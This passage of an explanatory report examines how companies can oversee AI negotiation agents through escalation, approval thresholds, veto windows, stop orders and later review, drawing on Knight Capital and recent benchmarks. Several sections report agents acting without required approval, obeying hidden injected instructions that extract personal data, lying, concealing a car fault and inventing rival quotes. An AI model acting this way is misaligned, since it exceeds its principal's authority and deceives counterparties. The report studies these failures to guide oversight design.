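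The agent's own judgement is a poor safeguard against manipulation, because an agent that has been tricked will not detect anything to report. Software can screen for some signs of manipulation, such as text that imitates an automated notice. It can also catch some dishonest tactics by the agent itself, for example by holding back any message that mentions a rival quote when the company has none on file. But that check would probably miss "other suppliers have been more flexible", which suggests a rival without mentioning a quote. A second language model could look for such hints, though it would also make mistakes.

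### What an answer is worth

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an experimental assistant whose development he led at Microsoft. LookOut decided when to start a dialog with its user and when to intervene. The paper compares the expected utility of acting, doing nothing and asking, where expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability. The software should act if it is confident enough that the user wants an action, do nothing if it is confident enough that the user doesn't, and ask if its confidence falls between those two thresholds.

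Suppose the seller offers the chairs at $205 each, or at $213 with a longer warranty. The warranty is worth either $15 or $3 a chair to the company, and the agent assigns each value a 50% probability. The table shows the company's gain per chair, measured against its $220 limit.

| | Warranty worth $15 | Warranty worth $3 | Average | Expected gain on 200 chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at $205 | $15 | $15 | $15 | $3,000 |
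| Buy at $213 with the warranty | $22 | $10 | $16 | $3,200 |
| Ask, then choose | $22 | $15 | $18.50 | $3,700 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to buy the warranty, which has an expected gain of $3,200. Asking first raises the expected gain to $3,700, so the answer is worth $500.

That figure holds only if the seller waits. If the seller might leave while the agent asks, and the company then gains nothing, the expected gain from asking is $3,700 multiplied by the chance that the seller stays. This exceeds $3,200 only if the risk of losing the seller is below about 13.5%. If the interruption also costs $100 of the manager's time, the risk has to be below about 10.8%.

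The same numbers give Horvitz's two thresholds. If the seller is patient and an interruption costs $100, the agent should ask when it estimates a chance of between about 7% and 90% that the warranty is worth $15. Below that range it should buy the chairs without the warranty, and above that range it should add the warranty, in either case without asking.

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, extend this reasoning to a whole series of offers:

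value of asking = expected result of the best plan after the answer − expected result of the best plan now

A plan is the order in which the agent will make its offers. The plan's expected result depends on how likely the other side is to accept each offer. The agent asks a question only if the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking.

An answer that can't change the plan has no value, however uncertain the agent is. If the warranty were worth either $15 or $10, the agent should pay the extra $8 in both cases, so it has no reason to ask.

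Baarslag and Kaisers give the example of an agent that sells stored energy to a neighbour for a user called Alice. One deal has a known value to Alice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, and the agent can ask her whether it is worth more than 0.75. If the known deal is worth less than 0.625, the agent should offer the uncertain one first whatever Alice answers, so asking has no value. If the known deal is worth 0.7 and the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting each deal, the question is worth 0.024 by their formula. With a 40% chance, it is worth only 0.006, because Alice's preferences matter less when the neighbour is less likely to accept.

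In simulated negotiations, an agent that followed this rule did significantly better than one that never asked, as long as the penalty for each question was less than 6% of the best attainable result. It also did better than agents that always chose the question expected to split their uncertainty most evenly. The simulated users answered truthfully and the opponents made no offers of their own, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

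In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij look for the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences. That aim may suit an interview before the negotiation, when the agent can't yet tell which preferences will matter.

### Choosing between several questions

An agent may have several offers to ask about, and one answer can make the other questions unnecessary. Baarslag and Gerding's *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* treats the choice of which to ask about as a version of Pandora's problem, a puzzle from search theory about which of several closed boxes to pay to open.

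In their example, Alice's agent is buying software and the talks are nearly over. Having no deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question costs 0.2. The agent has three options:

- A risky offer from the supplier, worth anything from 0 to 1.
- A safe offer from the supplier, worth between 0.4 and 0.6.
- A counter-offer worth between 0.8 and 0.9, which the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting.

The agent calculates an index for each option. The index is the guaranteed result that would make the agent indifferent between stopping and asking about that option's value, given the burden of asking. The indexes are about 0.37 for the risky offer, 0.325 for the counter-offer and 0.30 for the safe offer. The agent asks about the option with the highest index first and stops when the best result it already has exceeds every remaining index.

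The agent therefore asks Alice about the risky offer first, although the safe one has the same average value. A good answer could end the search, and after a bad answer the agent still has other options. If Alice values the risky offer above 0.325, the agent accepts it without asking anything else. Otherwise, the agent asks about the counter-offer and then sends it.

Baarslag and Gerding's agent may make or accept only offers whose value the user has confirmed. This protects the user from an unexpectedly bad deal, but it works poorly when answering questions is a heavy burden. In their simulations, once the penalty for asking a question exceeded about 0.65, the agent did best by asking nothing and leaving without a deal. A company that made its manager confirm every term could similarly end up abandoning small purchases that weren't worth the manager's time. It could instead let the agent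 rely on its own estimates when little money is at stake.

### What a pause tells the seller

These models include a penalty for bothering the user, but they leave out how the other side may react to the delay in a real negotiation. If the agent has replied within seconds for six rounds and then takes 20 minutes to answer an offer of $205, the seller may conclude that a deal is close and refuse any further discount. If the company would otherwise have got another $2 off each chair, the pause costs it $400, most of the answer's $500 value.

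A seller that deals with the same agent regularly could also learn its mandate from its reply times. If the agent always pauses to ask the company when the price passes $215, the seller can infer that threshold from the delay. The company could prevent this by sending every reply after the same delay, say half an hour. The talks would take longer, which rarely matters for office chairs but could matter for goods whose price changes by the minute.

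Human negotiators often use "I have to check with my manager" as a tactic. It gives them more time and lets them return with one more demand that they can attribute to someone else. But a seller who believes that the buyer's agent lacks authority may save its best offer for the manager.

An agent should say it has to check only when that is true. Software could enforce this by letting the agent say so only after it has opened an escalation. The agent should also avoid explaining why, because a seller who hears "I need approval above $215" learns that the agent can pay $215 without asking anyone.

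### When nobody answers in time

Suppose the seller's offer expires at 4 p.m. and the manager has a 60% chance of answering before then. If the agent asks, and buys the chairs with the warranty when it gets no answer, the expected gain is $3,500. If it instead lets the offer lapse when it gets no answer, the expected gain is $2,220, less than the $3,200 it would get by not asking. In that case, asking is better than not asking only if the chance of a timely answer is above about 86.5%.

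If a question about preferences within the mandate goes unanswered, the agent should usually act on its best guess. It would have done so without asking, so the lack of an answer does very little harm as long as the seller waits.

When the agent asks for approval and gets no answer, it should treat the silence as a refusal. If the mandate requires approval above $215 and the seller asks for $218, the agent must not accept just because the manager is in a meeting. It can ask the seller for more time, make a lower offer or let the deal lapse. If good deals often lapse this way, the company can raise the threshold or name a second person who can answer. Under a veto window, the deal goes ahead unless someone objects in time, so a company should use one only where it is willing to treat silence as consent.

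The agent can avoid some of these problems by asking early. If the seller's price list mentions an optional warranty in round 2, the agent could ask the manager what it is worth while continuing to bargain over the price. The seller would see no pause, and the manager would have longer to reply. The question costs $100 of the manager's time, and the answer is worth $500 only if the seller offers the warranty, so asking early is worthwhile if the chance of an offer is above 20%.

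### A message the manager can answer

A good escalation message lets someone who hasn't followed the talks decide quickly. For the warranty, it could contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Is a five-year warranty worth more than $8 a chair to us ($1,600 in total)? |
| Alternatives | 200 chairs at $205 each with a one-year warranty, or at $213 each with a five-year warranty. Everything else is the same. |
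| Recommendation | Buy the longer warranty. The agent estimates its value at $9 a chair but is very unsure. |
| Expiry | The seller's offer ends at 4 p.m. today. |
| Default | Without an answer by 3:45 p.m., the agent will buy the chairs with the longer warranty. |

The manager only has to say whether the warranty is worth more than $8, which is much easier than putting an exact value on it. Baarslag and Kaisers' agent asks questions in the same form. The company could hide the recommendation until the manager answers, to avoid anchoring them. Stating the default lets a busy manager know what will happen if they ignore the message.

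Software should copy the prices and the deadline from the seller's offer into the approval request, because a model may get them wrong. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models as negotiators. In 27% of its negotiations, one model asked its principal to approve an amount the other side hadn't offered. The others did so in 7% or fewer. Some of these requests may have been attempts to get a counter-offer approved, but a principal who mistook the amount for a real offer would be deciding on false information.

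The manager's approval should also cover only the terms in the message. If the manager approves $213 but the seller has meanwhile raised the price to $216, the agent needs new approval.

### Do current agents ask when they should?

Liu designed SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test whether agents respect the duties that a human representative would owe a client. It covers 18 kinds of negotiation, including refunds, rents and second-hand sales. Many of the mandates resemble the one for the chairs, but have two thresholds. In one case, an agent negotiates a hospital bill of $5,450 for a patient. It may agree to pay up to $2,650 on its own, must ask before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must refuse anything higher. It must also ask before sharing the patient's pay stubs.

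The other side's offers follow fixed rules, and a simulated principal answers the agent's questions immediately. Asking a question uses one of the agent's ten turns, and the other side doesn't see the question.

All 17 models sometimes made a deal or shared a document without the required approval, at rates ranging from 2% to 23% of the 1,435 negotiations each model carried out. These rates would be higher if they counted only negotiations in which the agent reached a point where it had to ask. A simple program with fixed rules never made this mistake. It achieved the right outcome without breaching the principal's limit, authority or confidentiality in 92% of negotiations, compared with 75% for the best model. However, Liu wrote the program knowing how the test generated its cases, which gave it an advantage.

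New instructions during the talks also caused errors. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit at the agent's third turn. After such a change, 13% of the agents' deals met only the old limit. A manager's answer may therefore have little effect unless the software also updates the limits it enforces.

Liu also varied the other side's tactics. False deadlines and invented policy limits had little measurable effect on the models, but hidden instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. In one case, the other side's message contained a fake compliance check that asked for a passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. This supports using software to screen messages instead of relying on the agent to detect manipulation.

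For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, Liu compared several ways of preventing these errors.

| Safeguard | Negotiations with a step taken without required approval | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 12% | 59% |
| Checklist of the agent's duties | 8% | 55% |
| Strict instructions to distrust the other side | 3% | 26% |
| Code that checks binding steps | 2% | 54% |

The strict instructions prevented most unauthorised steps, but the agent made fewer than half as many deals. The code prevented slightly more of these steps and reduced the number of deals far less. It never inspected the messages, so it didn't stop the agent from revealing private information. The share of fully successful negotiations rose only from 30% to 33%, which could be chance.

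Liu tested only models that anyone can download and run, and turned off or limited their reasoning. The leading commercial models may ask more reliably. Even so, a company that already knows when it wants the agent to ask has good reason to put that rule in code.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about whether agents can judge when to ask. Each negotiation is over a single amount, so a choice like the one about the warranty never comes up. An unnecessary question uses up a turn but doesn't annoy anyone, and the other side doesn't see the pause, so it can't read anything into it. To test an agent's judgement, researchers would have to leave some preferences unclear in its mandate, penalize it for each question and let the seller react to delays.

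### Negotiating norms and draft standards

According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), as relayed by NDTV Profit in October 2026, Anthropic was working on "negotiating norms" for agents that represent people with conflicting interests. The company is reportedly considering how often an agent should seek human guidance and how it can judge other agents' reliability without growing increasingly suspicious of them. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

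Clubic describes the issue as when an agent should return to its user, and Colliander as how often. The warranty calculation suggests that timing matters more than frequency. An agent that checked in every third round would sometimes interrupt the manager needlessly, and might still have to decide about the warranty alone between check-ins. How suspicious the agent is also matters, because one that treated every hard bargainer as a manipulator would escalate constantly.

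*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a technical standard for escalation. It is one person's draft and expires in December 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not endorsed it. The draft is also visibly unfinished, since its introduction mentions five classes of trigger but a later section defines ten.

Under Sato's proposal, software outside the agent enforces the pause. A policy rule can trigger it, or the agent can declare that it needs human judgement. The software then blocks any further step in the transaction until a person decides or the time runs out. It can contact several people in a set order, and it applies a preset default if nobody answers. Sato contrasts this with CHEQ, another proposed protocol, in which the agent chooses when to request confirmation.

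Some thresholds in the draft only trigger a notification to a person while the agent continues. For the chairs, the company might want to be notified when the price passes $205 and to have the agent stop at $215.

The draft also has the software record each time certain rules triggered an escalation but the agent declared no uncertainty. Over hundreds of purchases, these records would help the company decide how far to trust the agent's judgement, though they can't reveal problems that both the rules and the agent missed.

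Sato's examples come from network management, healthcare and legal documents, where stopping all activity is often the safest response. In a negotiation, however, the seller may interpret silence as a refusal or a bluff. A company that adopted the proposal would have to decide whether a paused agent may still send a holding reply, such as a promise to answer by 4 p.m.

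## Can a person refuse the deal, stop the talks or undo the result?

Escalation lets a person act only when the agent, or the software around it, refers a decision to them. The company may also want to act unprompted, by refusing the terms before they bind (ratification), stopping the agent while it is still bargaining (interruption) or getting out of an agreement already made (reversal). The options left depend on how far the deal has gone. The table follows an offer of $198 a chair, or $39,600 for the order.

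| State of the deal | What has happened | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Offer outstanding | The agent has offered $198 and the seller hasn't replied | Stop the agent and try to withdraw the offer |
| Agreed subject to approval | The seller has accepted but the manager hasn't signed off | Refuse the deal without breaking a contract |
| Binding | The manager has approved | Cancel if the contract allows it, or ask the seller to release the company |
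| Performed | The seller has delivered and the company has paid | Return the chairs for a refund, if the contract or the law allows it |

If the company requires no approval, the agent's outstanding offer becomes a binding contract whenever the seller accepts it. Stopping the agent after that does not cancel the purchase. Canceling also becomes more expensive at each stage, because the seller sets stock aside, turns other customers away and eventually ships the chairs.

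### How an approval step affects the price

An approval step can change the price even if the manager never refuses a deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe a buyer who simply claims that $16,000 is the limit. But the buyer might be an agent for a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

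In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) developed the idea for treaties and other agreements that need approval at home. He calls the range of agreements that would get this approval the "win-set". A negotiator with a small win-set can turn down demands by saying they would never pass. But the smaller each side's win-set, the greater the risk that the two don't overlap and the talks fail.

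Both effects can appear in the chair purchase. Suppose the seller would accept $180, the company would really pay up to $220, and the two sides tend to settle halfway, at $200. If the seller knows that the manager refuses anything above $205, the halfway point falls to $192.50, which saves the company $1,500. But if the seller's minimum is $210, the manager's limit prevents a deal at $215 that would have gained the company $5 a chair. If these are the only two possible minimums, the $205 limit helps the company on average only when the chance of the $180 minimum is above 40%.

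The seller also has to believe that the manager would refuse. Putnam notes that people approve a wider range of agreements when having no agreement would hurt them. A seller who knows that new staff arrive on Monday will expect the manager to sign at $215, whatever the manager's reputation. A quote of $205 from another supplier would make a refusal easier to believe. If the agent's limits already exclude every deal the manager would refuse, the approval step adds no bargaining power.

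Schelling's buyer gains only because the seller can see the limit. A company usually hides its $220 limit, since a seller who knew that figure would ask for it. It could benefit from showing a lower limit that it can't easily change, but this is hard to arrange with software because a manager can edit a mandate in seconds. Schelling also notes that a commitment to a third party is weaker if the other side can bargain with that third party directly. This conflicts with escalation, because a seller who wants the limit raised can also approach a manager who is always available to answer the agent's questions.

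Putnam treats ratification as a yes or no to the proposed terms. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys models ratification in which a refusal sends the negotiators back to bargain again. The ratifier may then reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, although the delay hurts everyone. In this model, the approval requirement helps a negotiator even when the ratifier would prefer any deal to none, unless the negotiators are very impatient and what they are dividing is hard to split. A purchase of chairs needed by Monday may well be an exception of this kind.

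Direct experimental evidence on agents whose deals need approval is hard to find. Choy, Hamman and colleagues studied ultimatum bargaining, in which one side proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it. Proposals were significantly more generous when principals had to use hired agents than when principals made the proposals themselves. However, only the recipient could reject a proposal, so the result doesn't show what effect a principal's veto would have. In Liu's benchmark, some deals need the principal's approval, but the other side follows fixed rules and can't bargain differently in response. Claims about how requiring approval affects price therefore rest mainly on theory and examples from diplomacy.

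### What the seller holds back

A seller who expects the manager to ask for more will not offer the agent its lowest price. Suppose the seller would accept $190 but expects the manager to demand another $5 off before signing, so it stops at $195 with the agent. If the manager makes the demand, the price falls to $190 and the company has only lost time. If the manager approves $195, the company pays $1,000 more than if the seller had trusted the agent's word.

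Putnam recounts that American trade negotiators promised in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule, but Congress failed to ratify the change. He argues that Congress's power to block agreements strengthens American negotiators but makes other countries warier of dealing with them.

Congress responded in the Trade Act of 1974 with a "fast track" procedure. Congress votes within a set time on the bill that implements an agreement and can't amend it (Congressional Research Service, *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)*, 2022). Supporters say amendments could damage American negotiators' credibility and unravel a finished agreement. The Washington Times (2013) reported trade analysts' view that no other major country would negotiate concessions if Congress could change the final deal.

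That is an opinion from people who follow trade policy, and nobody has measured how much other countries would hold back. Even under the procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has had the administration renegotiate chapters of several agreements before voting on them. By the end of 2022, Congress had approved every agreement submitted under the procedure, though this may be partly because negotiators avoided terms it would have rejected.

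A company could adopt the same rule. Its agent would say at the start that any deal needs a manager's approval, and that the manager will accept or refuse the contract as a whole. If the manager wants a change, the seller may withdraw its concessions too. Suppliers will believe the rule only if the manager keeps to it. If the manager regularly approves deals "subject to a small discount", suppliers will learn to add that discount to their prices.

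### Choosing which deals need approval

The company can require sign-off on every deal, require it only above a threshold, or let deals take effect unless the manager vetoes them within a fixed period. Zhu and colleagues suggest veto windows for AI delegates but didn't test them.

Requiring a manager to sign off on every deal gives the strongest protection if the manager reads the contracts. It suits a company that makes a few large purchases. If a company makes hundreds of small ones, the manager may start to approve them by habit, and some sellers will withdraw while they wait.

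A threshold lets the manager concentrate on the deals that could do the most damage, but the company has to choose carefully what it measures. If every contract above $20,000 needs approval, an agent could buy the 200 chairs in two contracts of $19,800 each, even without intending to avoid review. Counting everything bought from one supplier in a month toward the threshold would catch this. A $5,000 contract can also be risky if it renews automatically every year or gives the seller exclusive rights, so unusual terms should need approval at any price.

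With a veto window, the company might tell the seller that the order takes effect at noon the next day unless the company cancels it first. The manager can then ignore ordinary deals. The main difference from sign-off is that the order goes through if the manager doesn't respond.

The earlier example of 1,000 deals shows what each arrangement costs when that happens. In that example, 2% of deals were bad and lost $5,000 each, and delaying a good deal cost $1,000 on average because one seller in five walked away. Suppose the manager doesn't review 100 of the deals in time.

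| If the manager doesn't respond | Effect on the 98 good deals | Effect on the 2 bad deals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required sign-off: the deal lapses | About 20 sellers leave | None takes effect | $98,000 |
| Veto window: the deal takes effect | None is lost | Both take effect | $10,000 |

On these assumptions, the veto window is much cheaper. Required sign-off is better if more than about 17% of deals are bad, or if a bad deal loses more than $49,000. This supports using both, with sign-off for deals that could lose a lot of money and a veto window for the rest.

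A veto window also burdens the seller, which has to keep the chairs available while the company can still cancel. If there is a 10% chance that the company finds the same chairs for $10 less before noon, the window is worth $200 to the company, and the seller may raise its price to cover the risk of losing the order. The company could reassure the seller by agreeing to cancel only for specified reasons, such as a wrong total or terms outside the agent's mandate. It would then give up the chance to switch suppliers but could still correct the agent's errors.

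### Why a stop order can come too late

Stopping most programs ends what they do. A negotiation agent leaves offers behind, and the seller can accept them after the agent has stopped.

Suppose the agent offers $198 at 10:00. At 10:01 the manager learns that another department has already bought chairs, and orders the agent to stop. The agent obeys and sends nothing more, so the seller has no reason to think the offer has ended, and accepts it at 10:02. The law determines whether the company must now buy the chairs, but even if it doesn't have to, it has a dispute with a supplier.

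The manager could have sent the seller a withdrawal at 10:01, but the seller might have accepted before reading it. Schelling describes a similar problem in bargaining by post. Each negotiator may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them committed to incompatible terms.

A company can avoid the problem by controlling the moment at which an offer becomes a contract:

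1. Each offer has an expiry time. Ninety seconds may be enough between two software agents, while a human seller might need a day.
2. Each offer states that there is no contract until the company's system confirms the seller's acceptance.
3. Before confirming, the system checks whether anyone has revoked the agent's authority. It makes this check and records the contract in a single operation, so a stop order can't slip in between.

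A 90-second expiry would have ended the offer at 10:01:30, before the seller accepted. With a longer expiry, the acceptance would reach the company's system at 10:02, and the system would detect the stop order from 10:01 and notify the seller that the offer is no longer available. If the system had already confirmed an acceptance at 10:00:30, the contract would stand and the stop order would affect only later moves.

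This arrangement makes the company's offers less firm. A seller has to commit first and wait to learn whether the company is committed too, so it may hold back its best price. The company can reduce this uncertainty by promising that its system will confirm within seconds unless there is a stop order.

The stop order also has to reach every negotiation. In the earlier example of a company with a $1 million budget, the agents could have 20 offers of $50,000 open at once. If each seller has a 30% chance of accepting and the stop order leaves those offers open, the company will still end up with about six contracts, worth $300,000. The company should keep the money for each offer reserved until the offer expires or the seller acknowledges its withdrawal.

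The manager needs one control that freezes a single negotiation and another that freezes them all, because stopping everything is wasteful when only one negotiation has gone wrong. Both controls should let the manager either leave the current offers open or withdraw them. A pause is enough if a seller asks an odd question, but the offers must be withdrawn if the agent has started offering the wrong product.

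A company that is legally free to withdraw can still damage its relationship with the seller by doing so. Putnam distinguishes negotiators who choose to break a promise from those who can't get it approved at home, and notes that the other side may struggle to tell which it is. A seller told that "a fault" stopped the agent may suspect that the company found cheaper chairs. The company is more likely to be believed next time if it gives this explanation only when it is true and can say what the fault was.

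### The Knight Capital failure

Stock markets have long used software that commits money faster than people can follow. In one of their worst failures, people could watch the software but couldn't stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a large broker lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

Knight had installed new software for sending customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held old code that no longer kept track of how much of an order it had filled. When 212 small orders reached the server, it kept buying and selling for about 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Each minute added an average of about $10 million to the eventual loss.

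Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

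Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the faulty code as well. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

In 2010, the SEC adopted the rule that Knight later broke. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that would take the firm past its preset limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight had assessed its own controls and concluded that it complied. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Since 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required both pre-trade limits and a kill function, which lets a firm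 immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

A company with negotiation agents could make the same mistakes. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left out orders that had been sent but not yet filled, and a purchasing budget might similarly include signed contracts but leave out open offers. A manager watching 40 negotiations on a screen would be no better placed than Knight's staff if the screen were not connected to the software that sends the offers. The company should also decide in advance who may stop the agents and what signs would justify it, and should practise stopping them. When something looks wrong, it should first stop new commitments and then look for the cause.

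The comparison has limits. An exchange receives orders and cancellations in one place and puts them in sequence, while a chair seller may hold an offer in an e-mail that the company can't recall. A broker can usually sell unwanted shares within days, if at a loss, but a company may have no way to resell 800 surplus chairs. Knight's trades were also so abnormal that a count of orders could reveal the fault. An agent that concedes too quickly produces ordinary-looking contracts, so the kind of control that would have saved Knight might never detect the problem. And because shares trade largely anonymously, cancelling an order offends nobody, whereas withdrawing an offer may offend a supplier.

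### Undoing a deal

Once a deal is binding, the company can reverse it only if the seller agrees, or if the contract or the law gives it a right to cancel. The easiest way to arrange such a right is a cooling-off clause, which gives the company a few days to cancel. The contract still takes effect at once, whereas a veto window would delay it.

Suppose the clause lets the company cancel the $39,600 order within 48 hours for a fee of 5%, or $1,980. If 2% of deals are bad and a reviewer catches 80% of them in time, the company will use the clause in 1.6% of its purchases. Each time, it avoids a $5,000 loss and pays the fee, saving $3,020. The clause is therefore worth about $48 per order, or 24 cents a chair, before paying the reviewer. If the seller charges an extra dollar per chair for the clause, the company should decline it. For a contract on which a mistake could lose $100,000, the same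 clause would be worth nearly $1,600.

The seller will ask for less in return for a right to cancel if it has done little work before that right ends. For example, a manufacturer could agree to wait 48 hours before cutting fabric, and would lose almost nothing if the company cancelled in that time. The company could also order 20 chairs first and the other 180 after someone has checked the first batch, though it might lose a bulk discount. Both arrangements delay delivery, which is a problem if the new staff need their chairs on Monday.

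After delivery, undoing the deal usually means returning the chairs, and the company may have to pay for transport and restocking. If the agent told the seller that the company could pay $220, the seller will still know that when the company needs more chairs next year. The supplier that quoted $205 may also have sold its stock by then, so the company may not be able to take that offer instead.

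## How can a person check the agent's tactics and results afterwards?

After the chairs arrive, the manager can still ask whether the agent behaved acceptably and whether $198 was a good price. The answers may differ, since an agent can get a low price by lying, or negotiate honestly and still overpay.

### A standard for tactics

To judge the agent's conduct, the manager has to know which tactics the company accepts. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* explains that Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers, who also bargain for other people, to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment adds that estimates of value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The rule doesn't bind software, but a company could adopt it for its agents.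 NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes.

| Conduct | Example | Does Rule 4.1 forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about the limit | The agent declines to say what it can pay | No |
| Bluffing about the limit | "We can't go above $200" | Ordinarily not |
| False statement of fact | "We buy 2,000 chairs a year" | Yes, if the lawyer knows it is false and it matters to the deal |
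| Invented rival or deadline | "Another supplier has quoted $185" | Probably, if the claim is specific |
| Extracting private data | A message with hidden instructions for the seller's agent | Not directly |

Silence is acceptable because a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, according to Kansas Courts' comment. Under the Washington Courts version, a partly true statement can amount to a false one. If the agent said that no rival had quoted more than $190 when no rival had quoted at all, the statement would be true but misleading.

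Invented rival offers are harder to classify. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* treats a car owner's claim to have a higher offer as normal haggling between ordinary people. For lawyers, State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* rules out false claims that are specific and verifiable, such as a false cost figure. By that test, an imaginary quote of $185 would not be allowed, while "we hope to pay less elsewhere" is probably just posturing.

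The rule can be criticised as too lenient, because a buyer who says "we can't go above $200" but has authority to pay $220 is trying to create a false belief. Todd writes in a column for the District of Columbia Bar that the rule "permits a degree of guile". A defender of the rule could reply that experienced negotiators expect such bluffs and discount them, but this defence is weaker if the seller is a small firm with little experience of negotiation, or if the same agent repeats the bluff to thousands of suppliers. A company could set a stricter policy that lets the agent keep its limit private but not lie about it.

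The rule also covers only statements the lawyer knew were false, as The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) points out. This requirement makes little sense for a language model, because nobody can easily establish what it knows. A reviewer can instead ask whether the statement was false and whether it could have affected the deal. An invented quote misleads the seller whether or not the agent "knew" it was false.

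Rule 4.1 covers statements, so it gives little guidance on attempts to extract private data. Asking for the seller's lowest price is ordinary bargaining, because the seller can decline to answer. Hidden instructions are meant to bypass that choice, so a company should forbid them separately.

### Warmth, dominance and manipulation

The competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* tested many tactics at once. Each entrant's agent negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a rental contract and a job. Liang and Xu give the published totals as 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. The researchers scored the value each agent won, the value the two sides created together, the number of turns and the impression the agent left on its counterparty.

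The researchers also had a language model rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Warm agents reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations, this earned them more points overall, although they won fewer points per deal. Dominant agents won more points per deal but created less combined value for the two sides.

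According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one entrant told an agent to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will stay anyway. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and newer ones may react differently.

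These results show why a reviewer should include failed negotiations. Suppose a ruthless agent pays $190 a chair but closes half its deals, while a warm one pays $198 and closes 90%. Measured against the $220 limit, the warm agent gains the company an average of $3,960 per negotiation and the ruthless one $3,000. A reviewer who looked only at invoices would rate the ruthless agent higher.

An agent that used hidden instructions to extract private information was among the top agents for value won, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. A company that looked only at prices would have considered it one of its best negotiators. The agent's designer worked for a firm that provides AI negotiation systems to large companies, so commercial developers probably already know the technique. The overall winner instead analysed its goals and limits carefully before each negotiation.

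A reviewer should also check the seller's tactics, including the legitimate ones, because hard bargaining can hurt results almost as much as manipulation. In Liu's *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, embedded instructions lowered the share of fully successful negotiations by 12 percentage points, stonewalling by 9, and extreme opening offers by 7.

### How often negotiating models deceive

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, only one side was given the other's limit. A judge model with access to both limits scored the better-informed agent's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant fully helpful. The models' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, and they rarely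 lied outright.

This deception brought little benefit. With all five models, the better-informed side won less than half of the surplus, although game theory predicts it should win more. But when the researchers trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. A company that keeps adjusting its agent to get lower prices might cause the same change without intending to.

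*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which uses exercises from business-school negotiation courses, reports lie rates of 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower rates for xAI's models. Figures like these depend on how a lie is defined. The honesty scale in *Used Car Salesbots?*, for example, penalises false claims about an agent's own limit, which Rule 4.1 mostly permits.

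Agents also conceal facts that would hurt their price. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), seller agents knew about a transmission fault, and every model withheld it when the fault threatened the sale price. An automated monitor flagged 83 to 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations. Sellers got higher prices when no monitor was present, so a company that rewards its agent for price alone may be rewarding concealment.

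In an Andon Labs test described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and negotiate with suppliers. Andon found that Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The model also identified price-fixing as potentially illegal at one point, but later proposed similar arrangements.

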